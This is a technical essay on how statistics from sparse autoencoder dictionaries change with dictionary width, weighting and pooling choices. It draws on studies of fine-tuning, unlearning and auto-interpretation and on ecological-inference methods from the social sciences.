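Many findings summarise a whole dictionary instead of one latent. A researcher may report how many latents fine-tuning altered, what share of them concern safety, or how many fire on both of two sets of texts. These statistics usually count each latent equally, so they can change with dictionary width even when the model stays the same.

### One vote per latent

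Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, and four of them, or 40%, are for computer code. In a wider dictionary, each of the other six splits into three, while the code latents stay whole. Code now accounts for 4 of 22 latents, or 18%. The model and how it processes code are the same, so the fall from 40% to 18% is due entirely to the dictionary's width.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of type A in the smaller dictionary. If each type A latent splits into $a$ latents on average and each of the others into $b$, the new share is

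$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The share stays the same only if $a = b$, which would be a coincidence if Michaud and colleagues are right that a continuously varying feature can absorb dozens of latents while an on-off feature needs only one.

A count and a share can also move in opposite directions. *ELROND* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster" from an image-generating diffusion model. Each gradient activated 32 latents, and a latent counted as active if at least one gradient activated it. The last column is calculated from the others.

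| Latents | Active latents | Share active | Gradients per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | 1,069 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 508 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 173 |

*ELROND* concludes from the falling share of active latents that extra latents mostly go unused, and recommends the smallest dictionary. But the number of active latents grows by 41% to 49% with every doubling of width and shows no sign of levelling off. The share is the right statistic for judging wasted memory, while the count is more relevant to how many directions the gradients contain.

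### Weighting by activation

One remedy is to weight each latent by its total activation over a body of text. Suppose each of the ten latents in the example has a total activation of 100. In a clean split, exactly one of the three new latents fires wherever the old one did, and just as strongly. The totals of the three then add up to 100, so code's share is 400 of 1,000 units, or 40%, in both dictionaries.

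Other changes in a dictionary do alter the totals, and the result depends on whether the analyst adds up activations or their squares:

| Change on one token | Sum of activations | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One latent at 1 gives way to a narrower one at 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Two perpendicular latents at 1 give way to a combined one at 1.41 | 2 → 1.41 | 2 → 2 |
| One latent at 1 gives way to two copies of itself at 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 |

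Squared activations are therefore safer when latents combine, and plain activations are safer when a dictionary contains duplicates. Neither corrects for absorption. If an analyst classes "starts with S" as spelling and "short" as vocabulary, absorption moves activation from spelling to vocabulary. A wider dictionary may also describe material that the smaller one missed. If that adds 250 units, none of them for code, the share of code falls from 40% (400/1,000) to 32% (400/1,250). Weighting correctly preserves this difference, because the smaller dictionary had overstated the share.

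Latents with similar directions often fire at some of the same positions. Zhang and Wang examined pairs from the same dictionary with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. In the average dictionary, 21.5% of these pairs fired at almost entirely separate positions and 29.9% fired at mostly the same ones. In the remaining pairs, the positions overlapped partly, or one latent's positions lay largely within the other's.

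Two latents that rarely fire together count as separate units, but they can still have similar effects on a given prediction. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they almost never fire together. Yet on 18 prompts where neither was active, adding either latent's direction raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word by about the same amount.

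### A fine-tuned model seen through its latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses latents to study what fine-tuning changes. Chopra trained separate copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, then compared activations on the same text before and after training. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and stayed fixed. The table gives cosine similarities at the end of training. Its latents come from dictionaries with about 262,000 entries.

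| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide substantial change in meaning. But 0.960 and 0.557 aren't on a common scale, and neither is a neutral measure of change. As Zhang and Wang found in other models, activation vectors cluster around a mean direction, which raises the similarity of any two of them. If two vectors share a component 4.9 times as long as the part that distinguishes each, their similarity is

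$$\frac{4.9^2}{4.9^2 + 1} = 0.96,$$

even if the distinguishing parts are at right angles. A similarity of 0.96 could therefore conceal a large change.

The latents have the opposite problem, because a threshold can magnify a small change. Suppose two latents have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes their scores from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The scores before and after have a similarity of 0.995, but the first latent switches off and the second switches on, so their activations have a similarity of 0. Narrow latents with similar directions should be especially prone to such swaps, so the similarity would fall as the dictionary gets wider. Chopra reports that the latents diverged at all three widths he tried (about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000), but he tabulates the similarity only for the widest.

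The ranking of the layers by how much they changed is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. Layer 22 changed more than layer 7 on all four tasks, whether one compares activations or latents. The ranking of the tasks is less reliable. At layer 22, refusal training changed the activations least of the four tasks, but it changed the latents as much as arithmetic did.

Chopra also asked which latents fine-tuning disturbs. He found the main directions in which activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. For each direction that flipped unusually many latents, he took the ten that flipped most often. A language model then sorted their descriptions into seven categories, one of which, "collateral", was for very specific or unrelated subjects. These are the results for layer 22:

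| Task | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 | About 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 13 of 50 (26.0%) | 6 of 50 (12.0%) |
| GSM8K | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 3 of 20 (15.0%) |
| WildJailbreak | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 1 of 10 (10.0%) |
| MultiNLI | 3 of 10 (30.0%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 3 of 10 (30.0%) |

With the narrowest dictionary, over 40% of the latents most disturbed by tool-calling training were collateral, compared with 12% with the widest. At layer 7, widening the dictionary raised the share from 30% to 50% for GSM8K but lowered it from 70% to 40% for tool calling.

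Chopra suggests that wider dictionaries separate subjects that narrow ones combine. This may be right, but the counts are small, and each list covers a different share of its dictionary. Ten latents are 0.06% of the narrowest dictionary and 0.004% of the widest, so the widest dictionary's list contains only the most extreme cases.

The weaker claim, that fine-tuning disturbs some unrelated latents, held at every width, as did Chopra's finding about safety. In all three dictionaries, refusal training was the only task with more listed latents at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). Because ten latents were listed per direction, these counts show only that Chopra selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. They give little information about how many latents flipped.

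The three directions may not have been unusual either. The first accounts for 89.3% of the variance in the change at layer 7, and Chopra kept only enough directions to reach 90%. If he kept three, none could have passed his test, which required a flip count more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, because the highest of three numbers is at most 1.41 standard deviations above their mean. When no direction passed, a fallback rule selected the top five, so here it would have selected all three. A result can therefore be stable across widths because the selection rule hardly depends on width.

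### Unlearning with wider dictionaries

Whether a wider dictionary is better can depend on the model. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested this on unlearning, which means trying to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They taught four models facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time.

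For each author, they ranked latents by contrast, meaning the average activation on text about that author minus the average on text about the authors to be retained. They then suppressed the 50 to 500 latents with the highest contrast and measured

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{rise in loss on the forgotten author}}{\text{rise in loss on retained authors}},$$

with a tiny constant added above and below to avoid division by zero. A value above 1 means that the model lost more of what it should forget than of what it should keep. These are averages over all layers:

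| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8,192 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16,384 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32,768 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

The results favor wide dictionaries for GPT-2 Large but narrow ones for GPT-2 Small, and Hatua and colleagues conclude that only larger models benefit from width. But they tested only four models from two families, which is weak evidence for a rule about size, and the training settings also differed. The weight on the sparsity penalty was 16 times smaller for the widest GPT-2 dictionaries than for the narrowest, while for Llama it stayed the same. Sparsity may therefore have changed along with width.

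The ratio also doesn't show how much damage the suppression did. Hatua and colleagues report the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Large, the widest dictionary was far more selective than the narrowest, but it raised perplexity on retained authors by 21.7, compared with 12.7 for the narrowest. In GPT-2 Small, the widest dictionary was less selective, but it raised perplexity on retained authors by only 10.3, compared with 42.1 for the narrowest. Ranking the two dictionaries by harm to retained knowledge therefore reverses their order in both models. However, the widest dictionary in GPT-2 Small also achieved much less forgetting, so its lower damage isn't a clear advantage.

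Layer was even less useful for predicting selectivity, which varied substantially across layers with no pattern common to the four models. Anyone using the method on a fifth model would have to test its layers too.

### The same 2,048 latents

Hatua and colleagues suspected that wide dictionaries help because they keep the forgotten author's latents apart from everyone else's. To check, they measured the overlap between $F$, the set of latents active on the forgotten author, and $R$, the set active on retained authors:

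$$J = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F \cup R|}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that the same latents are active on both. They calculated it over the 2,048 latents with the highest contrast and again over all live latents. In Llama, the two versions gave very different results:

| Latents | 2,048 as a share of the dictionary | Overlap, top 2,048 | Overlap, all live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50% | 0.909 | 0.944 |
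| 8,192 | 25% | 0.949 | 0.837 |
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 0.953 | 0.343 |
| 32,768 | 6.3% | 0.793 | 0.360 |
| 65,536 | 3.1% | 0.739 | 0.331 |

As the number of latents grows from 4,096 to 16,384, the overlap rises from 0.909 to 0.953 by one calculation and falls from 0.944 to 0.343 by the other. Selectivity increases over the same range. The figures for all live latents fit the researchers' explanation, but those for the top 2,048 contradict it.

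The trouble with the fixed cut-off, as Hatua and colleagues recognise, is that it takes in half of the narrowest dictionary and only 3.1% of the widest. A small example shows what this can do. Suppose ten latents are live, of which two fire only on the forgotten author and eight fire on both. Now split every latent into four that behave just like the original:

| Latents included | Overlap with 10 latents | Overlap with 40 latents |
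|---|---|---|
| All | 8/10 = 0.8 | 32/40 = 0.8 |
| Top 5 by contrast | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Top half by contrast | 3/5 = 0.6 | 12/20 = 0.6 |

The top five initially include three shared latents. After the split, eight latents fire only on the forgotten author, which is enough to fill all five places. The overlap drops to zero, although the dictionary separates the authors no better than before. Taking a fixed percentage of latents instead of the top five avoids this here, but only because every latent splits into the same number of pieces.

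The GPT-2 results resemble this example. Over the top 2,048 latents, overlap fell by about half from the narrowest to the widest dictionary, from 0.972 to 0.455 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.899 to 0.468 in GPT-2 Large. Over all live latents, it fell by only about a tenth, to 0.805 in Medium and 0.801 in Large. Most of the apparent separation may therefore come from the cut-off at 2,048 latents.

The result for Llama, where the top 2,048 latents at first overlapped more, needs a different explanation. One possibility is that a latent counted as active on a set of texts if its average activation was above zero, so a single weak firing could be enough. High-contrast latents tend to fire strongly or often and are likely to fire at least once on both sets. Rare latents are more likely to fire on only one set, and a wide dictionary can have many of them.

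Weighting would reduce the influence of stray firings. If $F_i$ and $R_i$ are latent $i$'s average activations on the two sets, a weighted overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(F_i, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(F_i, R_i)}.$$

The original formula counts a latent that averages 5 on the forgotten author and 0.01 on the others as fully shared, while the weighted formula counts it as barely shared. The weighted overlap still depends on dictionary width. If a "novelist" latent splits into one latent per author, the overlap on that part of the dictionary falls from 1 to 0 under either formula. The split helps unlearning because an analyst can now suppress one author alone, but the lower overlap does not mean that the model's representations of the authors have less in common.

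### Scores weighted by use

The one-vote rule also affects scores for the quality of a dictionary, such as the average accuracy of its labels. Zhang and Wang argue that latents with more influence on the reconstruction should count for more. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of all activation there,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and average this over inputs to get $\bar\rho_i$. Activation is very unevenly distributed. In the median dictionary in their benchmark, 3.3% of the latents supplied half of the total and 26.6% supplied 90%. An unweighted average therefore mostly describes latents that contribute little.

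Zhang and Wang scored each latent by having one language model describe it, then having a language model use the description to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fires. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of dictionaries.

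The dominance-weighted score for a dictionary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \bar\rho_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the accuracy for latent $i$. The average effect of the weights is modest. With equal votes, the two figures combine to 63.5%. If the dominant quarter gets 90% of the weight, roughly its share of activation, the score is 62.0%.

Comparisons between designs can change much more. TopK dictionaries averaged 63.1% over all four quarters, ahead of 59.5% for Gated dictionaries, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. On the dominant quarter alone, Gated dictionaries led by 60.8% to 59.2%. They were barely sparse, however, with a median of 1,383 active latents, so this lead is a weak reason to prefer them. Only four of the ten configurations with the best overall scores were also among the ten best on the dominant quarter.

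Dominant latents still had lower accuracy when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions and when they compared latents that fire about equally often. The difference was less consistent in larger models. The dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Analysts therefore can't assume that an unweighted score is too high, and need to calculate both weighted and unweighted scores.

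Width creates an additional problem for redundancy scores, because they concern pairs of latents. A common measure is the share of all pairs that have nearly the same decoder direction. Suppose every latent in a dictionary of width $W$ has exactly one near-duplicate. Then $W/2$ of the $W(W-1)/2$ pairs are redundant, a share of $1/(W-1)$. This is 0.024% for 4,096 latents and 0.0015% for 65,536, so the wider dictionary scores 16 times lower even though both are equally redundant. Zhang and Wang instead compared the number of near-duplicates per latent. In the median dictionary, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active latent.

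Weighting latents by use can let a few of them dominate the score. In the most extreme dictionary, a single latent supplied up to 60% of the activation on the average input, so the weighted score would mostly reflect that latent. This would be a good reason not to use weights if latents that fire on a large share of tokens were accidents of training.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) presents evidence that dense latents aren't accidents of training. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by these latents from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained new dictionaries on the remainder. At both widths tested, the new dictionaries had far fewer dense latents than the original dictionaries did, and far fewer than dictionaries trained after removing the directions of an equal number of other latents. The researchers also found that dense latents form pairs that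 point in opposite directions, so a plain count can include the same axis twice.

A weighted score may change less with dictionary width than an unweighted one, but more with L0. Zhang and Wang found that width had only a weak and inconsistent effect on dominance, but that sparser dictionaries often concentrated activation in fewer latents. In plain ReLU dictionaries, the correlation between sparsity and the share supplied by the ten most frequently active latents ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

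## Inferring from pooled activations to single tokens

Adding up a latent's activations over a body of text, as the weighted scores do, shows how much the latent fires but not where. Any pooling rule has the same limitation, because it reduces the activations on a passage's tokens to one number. Drawing conclusions about tokens from pooled numbers alone is a form of ecological inference, the problem of inferring facts about individuals from data on groups. Social scientists have studied this problem for about a century.

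### Robinson's correlations

Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He calculated each correlation across individuals aged ten and over, across the 48 states, and across the nine census divisions.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
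| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In Robinson's data, 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, which could happen if immigrants tended to settle where other residents were unusually literate. Concluding from the state figures that immigrants read better than natives would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern across groups also holds for their members.

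Robinson explains why group and individual correlations can differ by using a two-by-two table for each census division, which sorts people by race and literacy. The correlation across divisions depends only on the tables' marginal totals, while the individual correlation depends on the four cells inside. Many sets of cells have the same totals, so the group correlation doesn't determine the individual one.

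Data on individuals can also mislead if they leave out the groups those individuals belong to. According to Harvard Medical School, a reanalysis of Robinson's study found more illiteracy among both white and black residents of states with legal segregation, with a stronger effect on black residents. You couldn't see this in a list of individuals that left out their states. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose would seem to fire arbitrarily in a list of tokens without their context.

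### What passage totals can establish

Duncan and Davis showed in 1953 that group totals can rule out some possibilities about individuals. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Tam Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces their example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were non-white and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Even if every non-white woman worked in domestic service, the other 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. The share of white women in domestic service was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, while the share of non-white women could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

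The same reasoning applies to tokens. If a latent fires on a share $x$ of a passage's tokens and a concept covers a share $c$, the share $j$ on which they coincide must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; x + c - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(x, c).$$

Suppose the latent fires on 30% of tokens and the concept covers 80%. Only 20% of tokens lie outside the concept, so at least 10% must have both, and at most 30% can. The totals can't narrow this range any further, although its two ends describe very different latents:

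| Tokens with both | Share of firings on the concept | Share of the concept's tokens on which the latent fires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 12.5% | −0.76 |
| 24% | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 30% | 100% | 37.5% | 0.33 |

At 10%, the latent fires on every token outside the concept and on few tokens within it, while at 30% it never fires outside the concept.

Splitting the passage can narrow the range. Suppose the concept covers all of the first half and 60% of the second, while the latent fires on 50% of tokens in the first half and 10% in the second. The overlap is then exactly 50% of tokens in the first half and between 0% and 10% in the second, or 25% to 30% overall. Similarly, King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, shows that the tightest bounds for an electoral district come from averaging the bounds for its precincts. But adding new passages doesn't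 resolve the uncertainty about the old ones, because each new passage has its own unknown overlap.

An analyst who has activations and concept labels for every token can count the overlap directly. The bounds are useful when a dataset contains only totals. A label for the whole passage, such as "toxic", provides even less information because it doesn't show what share of the tokens the concept covers. Some concepts, such as politeness, may not belong to individual tokens.

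### Assumptions that give a single answer

Going from a range to a single estimate requires an assumption. Goodman's regression, also from 1953, assumes that members of a group behave alike wherever they live. Tam Cho and Manski apply it to two example precincts. In the first, 30% of voters are black and 60% of all voters choose the Democrat. In the second, the figures are 44.9% and 51.3%. If $b$ and $w$ are the shares of black and white voters who choose the Democrat, and both are the same in the two precincts, then

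$$0.3\,b + 0.7\,w = 0.6, \qquad 0.449\,b + 0.551\,w = 0.513.$$

The only solution is $b = 0.19$ and $w = 0.78$, which implies that the Democrat has far more support among white voters. To show how much this result depends on the assumption, Freedman and colleagues proposed a neighbourhood model, in which people in the same precinct vote alike regardless of race. Under this model, the Democrat gets 60% of both groups in the first precinct and 51.3% of both in the second. Both models fit the totals perfectly, but the neighbourhood model implies no racial divide.

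Goodman warned that his assumption holds only in special circumstances. Absorption would violate it for latents. In the earlier example of a news text and a manual, words starting with S make up 10% of the tokens in the news text and 8% in the manual. The S latent in dictionary A fires on 95% of S-words in both texts and on no other words, and Goodman's regression recovers both rates (95% and 0%) exactly from the totals. The S latent in dictionary B does not fire on "said", so it fires on 55% of S-words in the news text and 89% in the manual. For this latent, the regression gives a firing rate of −67% on S-words and 13.5% on other words, although the latent never fires on other words.

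King's method combines the bounds with a weaker assumption. It lets the two groups' behaviour vary between precincts but assumes the values cluster around a single peak, following a two-dimensional bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The bounds limit what is possible in each precinct, and the pattern across all precincts indicates which of the remaining values are likely. King tested the method on 3,262 Louisiana precincts with known black turnout. Nearly all the estimates were close to the truth, and the exceptions were in precincts with very few black voters. He also presented the method as a solution to the modifiable areal unit problem because its estimates should change little if precinct boundaries change.

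The main criticism of King's method is that it depends on an assumption that may be false. King argues that analysts can largely check the assumption using the totals. Tam Cho and Manski argue that both the estimates and the stated uncertainty are unreliable when the assumption fails, and that in most simulations the method gives almost the same answers as ordinary regression. Critics who tested it on data with known answers also found large errors that its diagnostic checks didn't reveal. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, welcomed the debate but disputed parts of the critique.

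A single peak would be doubtful for the S latent in dictionary B, because texts that use "said" often and texts that don't could form two clusters. It is more cautious to keep a range and narrow it with a mild assumption. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* does this by letting a group's behaviour change steadily with its share of the population, and tests the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets with known answers.

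### One number per passage

The choice of pooling rule can change which of two passages appears to contain more of a concept. Suppose passages A and B have ten tokens each, and a latent fires at strength 5 on only the third token of A and at strength 1 on every token of B. Max pooling ranks A higher (5 versus 1), while mean pooling ranks B higher (1 versus 0.5).

| Pooling rule | Passage A | Passage B |
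|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 5 | 10 |
| Maximum | 5 | 1 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |
| Fires at least once | Yes | Yes |

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains the trade-offs between mean, maximum and last-token pooling. The mean dilutes a signal that appears on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. The last token is the only one with access to the whole passage, because each token in these language models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. However, the model uses that position to predict the next token, which may not require a summary of everything before it.

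The result also depends on whether pooling comes before or after the SAE's encoder. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 on four tokens. Encoding each token and then averaging the latent's activations gives 0.75. Averaging the activation vectors first gives the latent a score of 0.75, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't fire.

The maximum has a further problem with long passages. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability $p$, the chance that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

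$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average. At that rate, a latent fires at least once in 21% of 128-token passages and 97% of 2,000-token passages. If all latents behaved this way, about 11% of the latents active in either of two unrelated 128-token passages would be active in both. For 2,000-token passages, the figure would be 95%.

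Real firings occur in clusters rather than independently, since a latent for chess fires repeatedly in a text about chess. If the same number of firings came in runs of ten tokens, only about 30% of 2,000-token passages would contain any. Clustering therefore weakens the effect of length but doesn't remove it, so comparing long and short passages by their maximum activation still partly measures length.

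### Serbian in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested several pooling rules on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which has the advantage that people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script. For each pair of versions, Karne divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. These are averages over all layers, using only the last token:

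| Comparison | What changes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Everything except meaning | 0.39 |

Unrelated English and Russian sentences had an overlap of 0.13. The four comparisons ranked in the same order with mean pooling and in a wider dictionary, but mean pooling gave erratic results from layer to layer. With maximum pooling, the overlap saturated near 1.0. Only last-token pooling clearly separated related sentences from the baselines. The order of the comparisons is therefore better supported than any particular overlap figure.

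Chance firings alone can't explain the saturation. Sentences averaged between 26 and 48 tokens, depending on language and script. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of at most 20, the average latent fires on no more than 0.12% of tokens, so it would fire by chance in only about 6% of 48-token sentences. Karne doesn't explain the saturation, but the maximum may have been taken over the activation vectors, coordinate by coordinate, before encoding. This could produce a vector unlike any in the dictionary's training data, which might activate many of the same latents for every sentence.

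Last-token pooling also limits what the study can show about labels. Karne selected latents with labels about content, such as "Olympic athletes", that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. At layer 53, these latents missed 7% of the English paraphrases but 30% of the Serbian versions. Karne concludes that the labels generalise poorly across languages.

A miss means only that the latent did not fire on the last token. The "Olympic athletes" latent could have fired on the Serbian word for "skier" earlier in the sentence. Karne also checked 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, so some latents had presumably fired on the English and Russian versions for another reason. The results show that these latents behave differently on the last token of Serbian sentences, but not that they fail to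 detect the concept elsewhere in the sentence.

### Comparing the rules

Other comparisons don't favour a single pooling rule. On 35 classification tasks with passages of up to 128 tokens, *AbsTopK* (2025) found that averaging SAE activations worked slightly better than taking the maximum. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses latents as search terms, found that summing activations was slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum. The paper suggests that repeated weak activations provide useful evidence, which the maximum discards.

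*Follow the Features* (2026) uses latents to choose training examples for a language model, and it got slightly better results with the last token's activations than with the mean across tokens. The combined score was 4.18 with the last token and 3.68 with the mean, but nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark, on which the trained models scored 2.24% and 1.96%. In *Measuring Concept Content*, which used texts about companies' environmental, social and governance practices, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two.

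Pooling can also make SAEs look better than they are. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) summed each latent's activations over a passage and recorded only whether the latent had fired. Classifiers trained on these records beat classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations. But according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the ordinary activations came from the last token alone. The SAE classifiers therefore had information from every token, while the others had only what the model had carried forward to the last token.

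The survey also describes a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which pooled SAE latents had a smaller advantage when the competing classifiers could also pool information from all tokens. It cautions that the studies differ in several other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. It recommends experiments that vary pooling while keeping the model, layer, data and labels the same.

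*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for pooling ordinary activations, using 17 concepts in three language models. It evaluated each rule by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. The best rule, which combines windows of tokens, averaged 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token.

This difference of 0.016 understates how much pooling can matter, because six of the concepts were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token. Changing the method for finding a concept's direction had a larger average effect, about 0.15.

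These comparisons show how well pooled activations classify passages, not how well they locate a concept within a passage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction to last-token activations, scored every token with it, and took the highest score. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. A direction that works at the end of a passage may therefore be a poor detector for earlier tokens. Fitting a direction to all tokens might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

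### Groups of latents

Pooling over latents creates a similar problem. If three latents fire on 10%, 15% and 20% of tokens, the share of tokens on which at least one fires is between 20% and 45%, depending on how much they overlap. If an analyst knows only that a group of latents fires on 30% of tokens, any particular member could fire on anywhere from none to all of those tokens.

Researchers use groups of this kind in attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Most nodes are latents, usually from a cross-layer transcoder, that are active on particular tokens, and each arrow gives one node's direct contribution to another. The graph can be too large to read even after researchers remove the less important nodes and arrows, so they sort related latents by hand into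 supernodes, based on what activates each latent and what it does on the prompt.

Grouping related latents into a supernode can correct some of the problems caused by splitting. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a small dictionary has one Texas latent that adds 6 to the score for "Austin". A larger dictionary may have four overlapping latents that add 1.5 each. Ablating one would make Texas look unimportant, while ablating all four as a supernode removes the full 6. Grouping also makes prompts easier to compare. If one prompt activates a latent for Texas cities and another activates a latent for Texas politics, an analyst can put both under "Texas".

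This repair can fail if the analyst has already removed the weaker members from the graph. Absorption is also hard to repair by grouping. If a "Dallas" latent has absorbed part of the Texas direction, the analyst may not see from its label that it belongs in the Texas supernode.

A supernode's effect can also misdescribe its members. In both of these constructed cases, the supernode adds 6 to the score for "Austin":

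| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Case 2 | 9 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

In the first case, all three latents contribute equally. In the second, one promotes "Austin", another has no effect, and the third makes "Austin" less likely. The claim that "the Texas latents promote Austin" is true of every latent in the first case but only one in the second. We can infer even less from the total here than we can for firing rates. Duncan and Davis could bound a share because it must lie between 0 and 1, but a contribution can be any size in either direction.

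The effects of ablating latents one at a time needn't add up to the effect of ablating them together. If either of two latents is enough to produce "Austin", ablating one changes nothing, but ablating both changes the answer. If the model needs both latents, ablating either one changes the answer. Ablating the pair changes the answer in both cases, so it can't show whether the individual latents are dispensable.

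Sorting latents by hand also introduces a choice similar to the one behind the zoning effect. A latent for Texas cities could go under "Texas" or "cities", and moving it shifts its contribution from one supernode to the other without changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is subjective. But unlike votes in a secret ballot, the individual contributions are still available in the attribution graph, so researchers can publish them alongside each supernode's total.

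## How to test whether a claim survives a change of resolution

Researchers can test how much a finding depends on the dictionary by repeating the analysis with other dictionaries. They need to decide in advance what counts as the same result, because a repeat rarely gives exactly the same number. Suppose a wider dictionary lowers the share of latents about law from 4% to 3%, but law still outranks medicine. A claim about the ranking has survived, but a claim about the 4% may not have.

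### Value, order and sign

To test a claim, an analyst fixes its wording, the procedure that turns a dictionary into a number, and a set of dictionaries. Let $T_g(D)$ be the number the procedure gives for dictionary $D$ and group $g$, such as a layer or a language.

| What the claim is about | The claim survives if |
|---|---|
| Value | $T_g(D)$ varies by at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ across the dictionaries |
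| Order | $T_g(D) > T_h(D)$ for every dictionary |
| Sign | $T_g(D) - T_0$ has the same sign for every dictionary, where $T_0$ is the value expected if there is no effect |

For example, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines latents that are active on words with two meanings. It reports the percentage of these latents that fail to tell the meanings apart, using dictionaries of two sizes:

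| Layer | 32,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

All five values survive with a tolerance of five percentage points, but only those for layers 0 and 5 survive with a tolerance of two. The order of the layers also survives, although layer 11's lead over layer 5 shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.2. The claim that a wider dictionary raises the percentage holds at four layers but fails at layer 11.

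The ranking can also change while the values stay nearly the same. For example, two layers might score 30% and 31% in one dictionary and 31% and 30% in another.

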